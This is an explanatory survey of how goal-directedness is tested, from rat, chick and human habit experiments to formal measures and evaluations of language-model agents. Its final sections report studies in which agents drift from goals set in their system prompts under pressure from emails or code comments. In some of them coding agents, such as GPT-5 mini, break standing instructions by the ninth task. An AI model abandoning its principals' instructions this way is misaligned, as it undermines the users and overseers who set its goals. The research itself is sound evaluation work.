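If a rat has a 5% chance of food in any second in which it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise, then ΔP, the difference between the two chances, is 0.05. If the experimenter adds a 5% chance of free food in every second without a press, ΔP falls to zero. Food follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. Lynn Hammond showed in 1980 that rats working for water press less under these conditions.

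The free rewards might simply distract the rat or satisfy its appetite. In later experiments, rats could perform two actions, each of which earned a different food, and only one of the foods also came free. The rats cut back mainly on the action that earned the free food. This rules out general distraction, but not the possibility that the rats had grown tired of that food.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a harsher version in which responding prevents the reward. An animal that acts to get the reward should learn not to respond.

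### Chicks and a retreating food cup

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built a runway in which chicks could reach food only by walking away from it. At four days old, the 40 chicks learned to eat from a cup in the runway. Photocells then tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for 20 chicks and half as far for 20 controls. The table shows the effect of each setting for a chick that starts 20 centimetres from the cup.

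| Chick's movement | New gap if the cup moves twice as far | New gap if the cup moves half as far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm towards the cup | 25 cm | 17.5 cm |
| 5 cm away from the cup | 15 cm | 22.5 cm |

To reach the cup, a control chick only had to walk further than usual, while an experimental chick had to walk away from the cup until it caught up. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half everything the chick could see moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute to reach the cup in each trial. The chick started 7.6 centimetres from the cup, and started further away after four successes in a row.

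When the whole surroundings moved, the experimental chicks succeeded on 22% of trials and the controls on 94%. When only the cup moved, the experimental chicks succeeded on 35% and the controls on 99%. Hershberger then switched off the tracking device, and every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials, so the experimental chicks could walk to a cup and were hungry enough to do so. In the reversed runway they mostly chased the cup away. Half of the chicks whose whole surroundings moved never succeeded four times in a row, even from 7.6 centimetres.

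Hershberger explains the chicks' behaviour by feedback. A chick normally acts to reduce its distance from the food, but in the reversed runway the same actions increased that distance, as in the miswired thermostat. Heyes and Dickinson take the chicks' persistence as evidence that approaching food does not depend on a belief about the effects of approaching. The two interpretations are compatible, because feedback can guide behaviour towards a goal without adapting when the effects of that behaviour change.

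Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that getting food about 30% of the time might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the example of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. Once pecking cancelled the food, the signal no longer predicted it, and the bird gradually stopped pecking. The food then returned, so the signal predicted it again and the bird started pecking again. It went through two such cycles in 40 trials. The bird resumed pecking because not pecking had brought food, and a belief that pecking brings food can't explain that.

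Some of Hershberger's chicks also got worse after succeeding. When only the cup moved, they learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape on the wall, which marked the spot where the cup would meet them. Later they began to turn round too early and chase the cup. One chick whose whole surroundings moved did better by sidestepping with its head up until the tape above the cup was directly in front of it, then lowering its head to eat. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials, but if it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the others. The experiment tested one response in very young chicks, and Hershberger allows that an animal might eventually reorganise its behaviour, so the results don't settle whether a chicken is an agent.

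### Actions that become habits

A behaviour that meets the criteria can later stop meeting them. In 1982 Christopher Adams let some rats earn 100 food pellets by pressing a lever, and others 500, before he devalued the pellets. In a later test without rewards, the rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less, but those that had earned 500 did not. Psychologists call a response a habit when the situation triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value.

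Dickinson argued in 1985 that a well-trained rat presses out of habit because it presses so steadily that it no longer experiences any connection between pressing more and eating more. He did not think the amount of practice itself mattered. In support of this, habits also develop after limited training if the reward rate depends very little on how fast the rat presses, as when food becomes available only after a certain time.

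Studies of brain damage suggest that goal-directed action and habit come from different processes. In *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000), rats with damage to the insular cortex, which is involved in taste, learned to press a lever and pull a chain normally. But letting them eat their fill of one food had less effect than usual on which action they performed. This deficit appeared only when they were tested without rewards. Apparently, they could respond to a food's lower value when they tasted it but had trouble using that value from memory.

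That result separates learning an action from adjusting to its outcome, but damage might simply impair the harder task first. Damage that has opposite effects is more convincing evidence. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau reported in 2003 that rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, ignored devaluation even after little training, while rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex stayed sensitive to it even after long training. Since infralimbic damage can prevent a habit from taking over, the capacity for goal-directed action presumably survives long training and the habit overrides it.

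### Overtraining people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues published an experiment in which 31 people pressed keys to earn two snacks, for either one day or three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with three days of training were less likely to cut back on pressing for that snack. This was still the only experiment that had produced habits in people through long training when *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to do so.

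De Wit and colleagues tried several tasks.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pressing keys to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Pressing keys for sweets and corn chips | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
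| Pressing keys for sweets and popcorn | 51 | 16 blocks of trials | 96 blocks of trials |

The experimenters devalued a shock by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other wrist, and longer training did not reliably reduce the difference. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but people with 96 trials per signal were as sensitive to devaluation as people with four. Longer training also made no difference in the two snack experiments, which closely copied Tricomi's procedure.

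After later failures, the debate is now about why overtraining doesn't work. According to *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), two other teams suggested that most people form habits in this task almost at once, so extra practice adds little. The paper instead attributes the failures to the use of snacks, because experimenters can't compel people to eat, and people may be embarrassed to overeat or unsure what the task is for. A version of the task that used money also found no effect of longer training. Molinero and colleagues report that contingency degradation also fails to detect habits in people.

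Habits seem to show more under time pressure. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Overtraining biased them towards the more practised set when they responded within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely disappeared at around 2.5 to 3 seconds. A person with a habit can therefore still pass a devaluation test if they have time to override it. Someone may also fail the test because their goal-directed control is weak, not because a habit is strong. De Wit and colleagues think this may explain why people with compulsive disorders fail.

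### Seeing agents on a screen

People readily see goals without running any of these tests. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a door. Of the 34 viewers asked only to describe what happened, all but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people.

In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues studied the beginnings of this tendency. One-year-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The experimenters then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, which suggests that the jump surprised them. Infants who had watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way showed no such difference. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants interpreted the circle's movement in relation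 to a goal, but not that they attributed beliefs or desires to it.

Even younger infants seem to do something similar. *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?* (2014) describes an experiment in which five-month-olds watched a person repeatedly interact with one object. They looked longer when the person switched to a different object than when the person interacted with the same object in a new place. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) explains how an observer can attribute a goal to behaviour without first attributing a mind. The observer accepts an outcome as the reason for an action if the action is a sensible way to bring it about in the circumstances.

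The infants' expectation resembles the criterion of counterfactual adaptation, because they expect the circle to take a different path when the barrier is gone. But the circle goes straight only if the experimenters draw it that way, and Heider and Simmel's triangles would follow the same paths if someone held a ruler across the screen. Perceiving agency is therefore evidence about the observer and the movements on display, not about what the moving thing would do if its actions had different effects. Appearances can mislead with real animals too, because a chick walking to a food cup in a normal runway looks just as purposeful as an animal that would turn round if walking away worked better.

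### Habits, instincts and goals

Passing these tests is good evidence that an animal performs a particular action for a particular outcome. Failing them is harder to interpret, partly because a habit can still serve a goal. Someone who drives towards the office on her day off is acting out of habit, but she has the habit because that route usually takes her where she wants to go. Likewise, a rat that presses for food it no longer wants acquired the habit when pressing brought food it wanted. Unlike the thermostat, which is useful because of its designer, the rat acquired its habit through its own learning and could in time learn to replace it.

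An innate response may have evolved because of its effects even though the individual animal has learned nothing about them. Natural selection presumably favoured chicks that walk towards food because doing so almost always brings them closer to it. Heyes and Dickinson accept that such behaviour is well adapted, but they hold that what matters is whether the individual's psychological processes are rational. In the conditions in which it evolved, an innate response looks just like one that the animal has chosen for its outcome, so they think only unnatural conditions, such as Hershberger's runway, can distinguish the two.

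## Measures of how well a goal explains behaviour

Often we have only a record of what a system did, and must judge from that whether it was pursuing a goal. We can't test it as Hershberger could test chicks, by rebuilding a runway to see how they would respond. Daniel Dennett argues that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. He distinguishes three ways of making predictions, which he calls stances. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing consists of. In the design stance, we assume that it does what its designer intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires make reasonable.

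Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone, whereas if we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. For a neural network that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

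### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two hypotheses. If the system is a *device*, some rule gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the best available action for that goal. The observer starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. Bayes' rule then gives

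P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average over all the devices. Each average is weighted by a prior, the probability that the observer gives to each particular agent or device before seeing anything.

In the most general version, a device or goal that takes ℓ bits to describe has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. This creates a difficulty, because a program that works out the best action for a goal is itself a device, and adding the same program to any goal turns that goal into a device. The odds in favour of an agent therefore have a fixed upper limit, however long the observer watches.

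Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises devices for computing time, since planning is slow. But their agents aren't penalised for time spent planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose an extra penalty for agents, for example by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. They don't derive the size of this extra penalty, and it could determine whether a borderline system is classed as an agent.

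Their experiments used simpler priors. A triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, along paths the researchers chose. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in the cell in front of it, which still allows hundreds of trillions of rules. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle was trying to reach one of the four balloons, each equally likely beforehand. Both hypotheses allowed for mistakes.

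| Path of the triangle | Favoured hypothesis | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

For the path that changed direction, the result depends on letting agents occasionally switch goals. If an agent must keep the same goal, the odds favour the device hypothesis by about a trillion to one.

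These odds don't measure how well the triangle pursued its goal. The roundabout route to the blue balloon produced larger odds than the direct route to the magenta one, partly because it gave the observer more moves to judge by. A high probability also doesn't mean that the favoured hypothesis predicts the path well. The observer judged the random path 92% likely to come from a device, but giving each of the four moves an equal chance would have predicted the path slightly better than either hypothesis did.

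The result also depends on which goals are on the list. When the triangle turned each time it met a wall, the calculation strongly favoured describing it as a device. Someone might reasonably have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the list contained only goals involving balloons.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare a goal with pure chance instead of with the list of devices. Their example is a mouse that can tell whether some cheese is to its left or right and then goes one way or the other. Because a mouse that wants cheese may still make mistakes, they imagine a family of model mice, one for each possible success rate, with each model as random as its rate allows. They then find the model that best predicts the real mouse and calculate how much better it does than guessing.

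The result is *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. Entropy here means the uncertainty, in bits, about what a policy will do. For a known utility function U, the formula is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log₂ π′(D | Pa_D) − log₂ (1/n_D) ) ].

Its terms are as follows.

- π is the system's actual policy, and U is the goal under test.
- Π_U is the family of models. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, it contains the policy of highest entropy that achieves it.
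- D is a decision, and Pa_D is the information available to the system when it makes that decision.
- π′(D | Pa_D) is the probability that the model π′ gave to the action the system took.
- n_D is the number of options, so 1/n_D is the probability that a random guess would give to the same action.
- E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows its actual policy, and Σ_D adds up the decisions.

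For a single decision, the models make the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how rational the model is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. If β is negative, it is more likely to choose worse options.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese nine times in ten, and the utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The best model also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a β of about 2.2. Nine times in ten, this model gave the mouse's action a probability of 0.9, the logarithm of which is −0.152. One time in ten, it gave the action a probability of 0.1, with a logarithm of −3.322. The average is

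0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−3.322) ≈ −0.47.

A random guess gives every action a probability of one half, so its average log probability is −1. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.53 bits.

| How often the mouse takes the better option | Average log₂ probability, best model | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 bit |
| Nine times in ten | −0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| Half the time | −1 | 0 bits |
| One time in ten | −0.47 | 0.53 bits |
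| Never | 0 | 1 bit |

A mouse that never goes near the cheese is unlikely to be avoiding it by accident, so the last two rows are not errors. For the same reason, the miswired thermostat scores as high as a working one. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance, which would distinguish the two thermostats.

The empowerment of the earlier system whose two actions go wrong one time in ten was also 0.53 bits, but those errors were in the outcomes of the actions rather than in the choice between them. If a mouse always chooses the right direction but slips the wrong way on ice one time in ten, its empowerment is 0.53 bits and its MEG is 1 bit. A mouse that chooses at random on firm ground has an empowerment of 1 bit and a MEG of zero.

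If we don't know the utility function, we can take the highest score for any function in some class Θ:

MEG_Θ(π) = max over U in Θ of MEG_U(π).

Usually the class consists of every utility function that depends on some chosen variable. If the variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three functions to try, for a mouse that likes cheese, dislikes it or is indifferent. This is because adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a nonzero constant, doesn't change the score. For larger worlds, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust the network to raise the score. This search can miss the best function, so it gives a lower bound on the score.

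A system's score can depend heavily on which variable is chosen. A mouse that always goes left, when the cheese is equally often on either side, scores zero for cheese but a full bit for its own position. It is also a theorem that if a system's actions affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier variable as for the later. So an agent with plans for next week must also appear directed at some state of affairs tomorrow. An observer can therefore detect goal-directedness without waiting a week, but can't tell from the score which of the two the agent wants for its own sake.

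### Reading internal states as beliefs

The evidence so far has been behaviour alone. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) start from a system's internal states and look for a consistent way to interpret them as beliefs. Such an *interpretation map* assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the possible states of some hidden world. When an input moves the system to a new internal state, that state's distribution must be the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old distribution and the input.

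One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for one input and down by one for the other. Call the inputs heads and tails. We can read the counter as trying to find out which way a coin is biased, if it takes for granted that the coin favours one side by 75% to 25%. Each extra head makes a bias towards heads three times as likely relative to the alternative, so when the counter stands at k, its belief that the coin favours heads is

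3^k / (3^k + 1).

The belief is 50% at 0, 75% at 1, and 90% at 2. This is consistent, because someone who was 75% sure that the coin favoured heads ought to become 90% sure after seeing another head.

But if we assume a bias of 90% to 10%, the same counter has a different set of beliefs, with 9 in place of 3 in the formula, and these are just as consistent. Nothing in the counter's workings favours one reading over the other. The beliefs must be consistent with each other but don't have to be true, so the coin could be fair, or there could be no coin.

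A counter that only receives inputs has no goal. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem of choosing actions to earn rewards without seeing the state of the world directly. A system counts as solving a POMDP if its internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about the hidden state, and if its output in each internal state is the best action given the corresponding belief. Biehl and Virgo propose to call a system together with such an interpretation an agent. Suppose our counter also guesses the next toss, choosing heads when it stands at zero or above and tails otherwise. If each correct guess earns a reward, the counter meets their definition.

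Biehl and Virgo deliberately depart from Dennett by testing whether the interpretation fits the system's internal workings exactly, not whether it predicts better than physics does. This requires a complete account of what happens inside the system, which they admit is a strong assumption. They also say they chose their definitions for precision rather than to describe living things realistically.

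Requiring an exact fit causes a problem for noisy systems. Virgo and colleagues show that if every input could move a machine from any of its states to any other, the only consistent interpretations assign the same belief to every state. Suppose our counter had a one in a million chance, at each toss, of jumping to a random number, with every number possible. It would guess almost exactly as before, and we could predict it almost as well by taking the intentional stance, but its beliefs could no longer vary with its count. Real brains and circuits are noisy, so a version that tolerated approximate updating would be more useful. Virgo and colleagues expect that one can be found.

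### Any behaviour is optimal for something

A goal may be too easy to find, because any behaviour is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to anything else. By this reasoning, even a thrown stone is an agent with the goal of following its exact parabola.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) turn this triviality objection into a theorem. They describe a system entirely by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, and pair it with an imaginary environment in which success may or may not occur at each step. The environment represents both what the system supposedly believes and what it supposedly wants. An observer may attribute these beliefs and desires to the system if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The theorem states that every system has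 at least one such attribution.

They also prove that a system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some environment if and only if the system is deterministic. A deterministic system's behaviour is the only optimal one in an environment where any departure from it permanently rules out success. A system that behaves randomly is a mixture of deterministic systems, and if the mixture is optimal, each of those systems must be optimal too, so the random behaviour is not the only optimal one.

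McGregor and colleagues point out that this is a challenge for *Agents and Devices*. Being optimal for some goal gives a system's behaviour no feature that could distinguish an agent from a device.

Orseau and colleagues can reply that the theorem guarantees a goal but not a short one. A hundred random moves with four options each take 200 bits to write down. The list is the same length whether we call it a goal or a rule, so the invented goal has no advantage over the rule. "Go to the magenta balloon" is much shorter than the list of moves it predicts. I think this is the natural reply, and it works well for clear cases.

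The penalty is less useful for borderline cases. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and a thermostat's two descriptions are about equally long, so a change of language could reverse the result.

MacDermott and colleagues instead restrict the class of goals to those that depend on variables such as the state of the environment, and not on the system's own actions. They agree that if the utility function may depend on those actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Under this restriction, no goal that depends only on which square a robot occupies can explain why it circles a block clockwise, because each square would have to be worth more than the one before it, all the way round and back to the start. But somebody has to choose the variables, and a system strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure may get a low score.

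Consistency constraints are the weakest of the three replies, though they do rule out particular readings. If our counter guessed heads on even numbers and tails on odd ones, we could no longer read it as trying to guess a biased coin. But the counter switches between odd and even at every toss, so we could read it as tracking a light that alternates between on and off, with a reward for matching it. Even the doorstop has a consistent reading, and Virgo and colleagues say only that we needn't take it seriously. To turn that advice into a test, they would need a measure of how trivial a reading is.

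McGregor and colleagues regard the abundance of readings as a strength of their approach, but concede that it doesn't yet provide a way to judge which are better. They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, which means doing as well as one's limitations allow. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle to show that limitations can change which behaviour a goal explains. In a simple form of the puzzle, the driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, or never does, he fails. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he succeeds one time in four, and no other policy open to him does as well. A goal can therefore single out random behaviour among drivers without memory, which the theorem shows is impossible for unlimited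 systems.

### Competent systems with low scores

A system can do its job perfectly and still have a low MEG, because the maximum score depends on the number of options. A switch with two positions can't score more than 1 bit per decision, even if it is always right. A system with 32 options, only one of which is good, scores about 1.52 bits if it picks the good one half the time and otherwise picks at random among the other 31. That is higher than the switch's maximum, even though the system is wrong half the time. Scores also add up over decisions, so a longer task allows a higher total.

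We could divide each score by its maximum, which gives the switch 1 and the other system about 0.3. But a system that always achieves an easy goal would still get a low score. If 8 of the 32 options are equally good, a system that always picks one of them gets only 2 bits out of a possible 5.

MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid of 40 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score measured against the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), although the policy was optimal in both cases. When they searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted them better.

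Their explanation is that MEG measures evidence. The more policies would succeed at a task, the weaker the evidence from a success that the system was aiming for it. Dividing MEG by the highest score possible for the particular goal would give every optimal policy a score of 1. A system that avoids the one bad option in a hundred would then score the same as a system that finds the one good option in a hundred, although only the second is unlikely to have succeeded by luck.

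Mistakes can also lower a policy's score disproportionately. A policy in the cliff world that made random moves 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for its true goal, while the search found another utility function for which it scored 26.1. A likely reason for the low score is that the models in the family make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, whereas this policy moved at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else.

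Comparisons between environments are harder still, because the score covers only the situations that a system meets. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different places. A score from one environment is also weak evidence of how a system would behave in another. The mouse with a fixed habit of turning right scores a full bit when the ice and cheese are arranged so that turning right is best, the same as a mouse that would adapt if the ice changed.

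MacDermott and colleagues suggest also calculating the score under interventions, but leave this for later work. In the mouse example, this might mean giving equal weight to the four arrangements of ice and cheese, and treating the arrangement as information available to the mouse. Turning right was the better choice in two of the four, so the mouse that adapts would still score 1 bit and the mouse with the habit would score zero.

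## Tests on language models and software agents

Many companies sell software as "agents", but they don't agree on what the word means. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two definitions in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI's requires a system to accomplish tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic's requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use. A program that files a user's expenses every Friday by a fixed procedure arguably meets the first definition but not the second.

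### Three working definitions

In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) catalogued 67 systems available in 2024. They looked for systems that combine four properties to a significant degree.

- *Underspecification*: the system can achieve a goal without precise instructions on how to do so.
- *Directness of impact*: its actions affect the world with little or no human help.
- *Goal-directedness*: it acts as if it were pursuing an objective.
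- *Long-term planning*: it works out how to approach a problem, makes a plan and carries it out step by step.

They left out any system that was not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, OpenAI's chatbot at the time.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* requires an agent to have a lasting effect, plan over multiple steps and keep a persistent record of its environment. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, from October 2026, requires a goal, a memory, a way to observe and act on the surroundings, and a *policy generator* instead of a fixed policy. The last requirement excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a chosen state, because it applies corrections that a developer wrote in advance.

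Suppose a user asks ChatGPT-4o, as it was in 2024, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a program that keeps crashing. ChatGPT-4o can search the web and suggest a change, but the user has to make it. Claude Code can read the files, edit them, run the program and try another change if it still crashes.

| Definition | ChatGPT-4o | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Fails, because a system must exceed its level | Passes on all four properties |
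| *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* | Fails, because its replies leave the program as it was | Passes, if its record of the project persists |
| *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction* | Fails without memory across conversations | Passes, because it generates its plan from the goal |

The last two definitions would give different results for a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and chooses its own searches to meet a user's objective. It seems to meet every requirement for a policy generator, but it has no lasting effect on anything outside the conversation.

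*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the original four properties with ones that are easier to check. For example, a system must reliably make at least three tool calls (requests to run a search or another program) without help, and must be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. The index includes Claude Code but leaves out GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, because Staufer, Feng and colleagues wanted general-purpose products, not because Copilot lacks agency.

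All these definitions sort products by what they can do. We need experiments to find out how consistently a system uses its abilities to pursue a goal.

### Having a capability and using it

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two, which maximum entropy goal-directedness does not. Their score is

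GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 centimetres, and a given model would average 18 if it used its full ability. If its towers average 17, its score is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by using them fully.

Everitt and colleagues test each part of a task separately to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. In one task, a model is given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but a single reading is typically off by about 10%. Averaging 16 readings would reduce the typical error for an 8-centimetre block from 0.8 to 0.2 centimetres. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and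 record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

In a second task, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task adds building the towers, with a 20% chance at each step that a random action replaces the model's own, and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines everything, including the measuring.

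Everitt and colleagues tested two models from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku), three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). Most scored below 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could be chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, which is taller than any block in the experiment.

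The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also helped, but didn't bring it up to its full ability.

A low score might still reflect a competing goal instead of a weak one. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be doing what its training rewarded. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, however, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model, at least on block-stacking tasks.

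Much newer models also differ in how well they use their abilities. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 models on simulated customer-service tasks for a bank. It used each model's results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills to predict how well the model would carry out steps such as choosing actions and recovering from errors. Claude Fable 5 scored 70.7 out of 100, above its predicted 62.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.8, below its predicted 68.5. Both gaps are well above the average prediction error of 4.5 points.

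The predictions come from how other companies' models performed, so this is not a repeat of the block experiment. Claude Fable 5 did better than expected from its test results, but that doesn't mean it used its abilities fully. All 15 models scored below 50 for judging when to continue, stop or hand the customer over.

### Keeping a goal over a long task

A software agent may pursue its goal at first and depart from it later, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions given before the conversation, to tell the model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. They then showed it emails and news stories that favoured the other goal but did not order it to change. The drift score, between 0 and 1, measures how much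 smaller a share of its budget the model invested in stocks that suited its assigned goal than it did in a run without this pressure.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain instruction to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when given one to minimise emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

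Models did worse when they had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its new investments correctly in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps, but in the hardest condition it sold almost all, rather than all, of the stocks left over from the temporary phase.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long, meaningless message. This produced much less drift, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the cause. They then restored the phase but replaced the model's own past responses with random text, and drift rose with the number of these responses. This suggests that models tend to repeat any pattern in their earlier responses, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.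 This resembles a rat's habit, except that the repeated behavior is in the conversation and the model's weights don't change.

The first of these results largely does not hold for later models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under similar pressure for 30 steps and found almost no drift. But when these models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, several of them drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 was resilient throughout. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out.

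Menon and colleagues also ran something close to a devaluation test. After the models had spent 15 steps maximising profits, the team rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions and left the rest of the conversation as it was. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched, much as people override habits more easily when they have time to think.

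A goal can also conflict with values that a model acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row, with a standing instruction to favour one value over another. Comments in the code contained arguments for the other value. When the instruction favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task. It drifted little when the two values were swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted towards privacy and security in some experiments but rarely broke instructions without pressure.

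### Looking for a goal inside a model

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model has lost its goal or is mistaken about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move through a maze-like grid to a goal square, one step at a time, with a text map of the whole grid in view.

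In one behavioural test, Arghal and colleagues varied whether the model needed a key. The model always collected the key when a locked door blocked the way, but did so in only 17% of runs when there was no door and the key was useless. This is a fairly direct test of counterfactual adaptation, and the model mostly passed without any retraining. However, 75% of its wrong moves in the grid without a door were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

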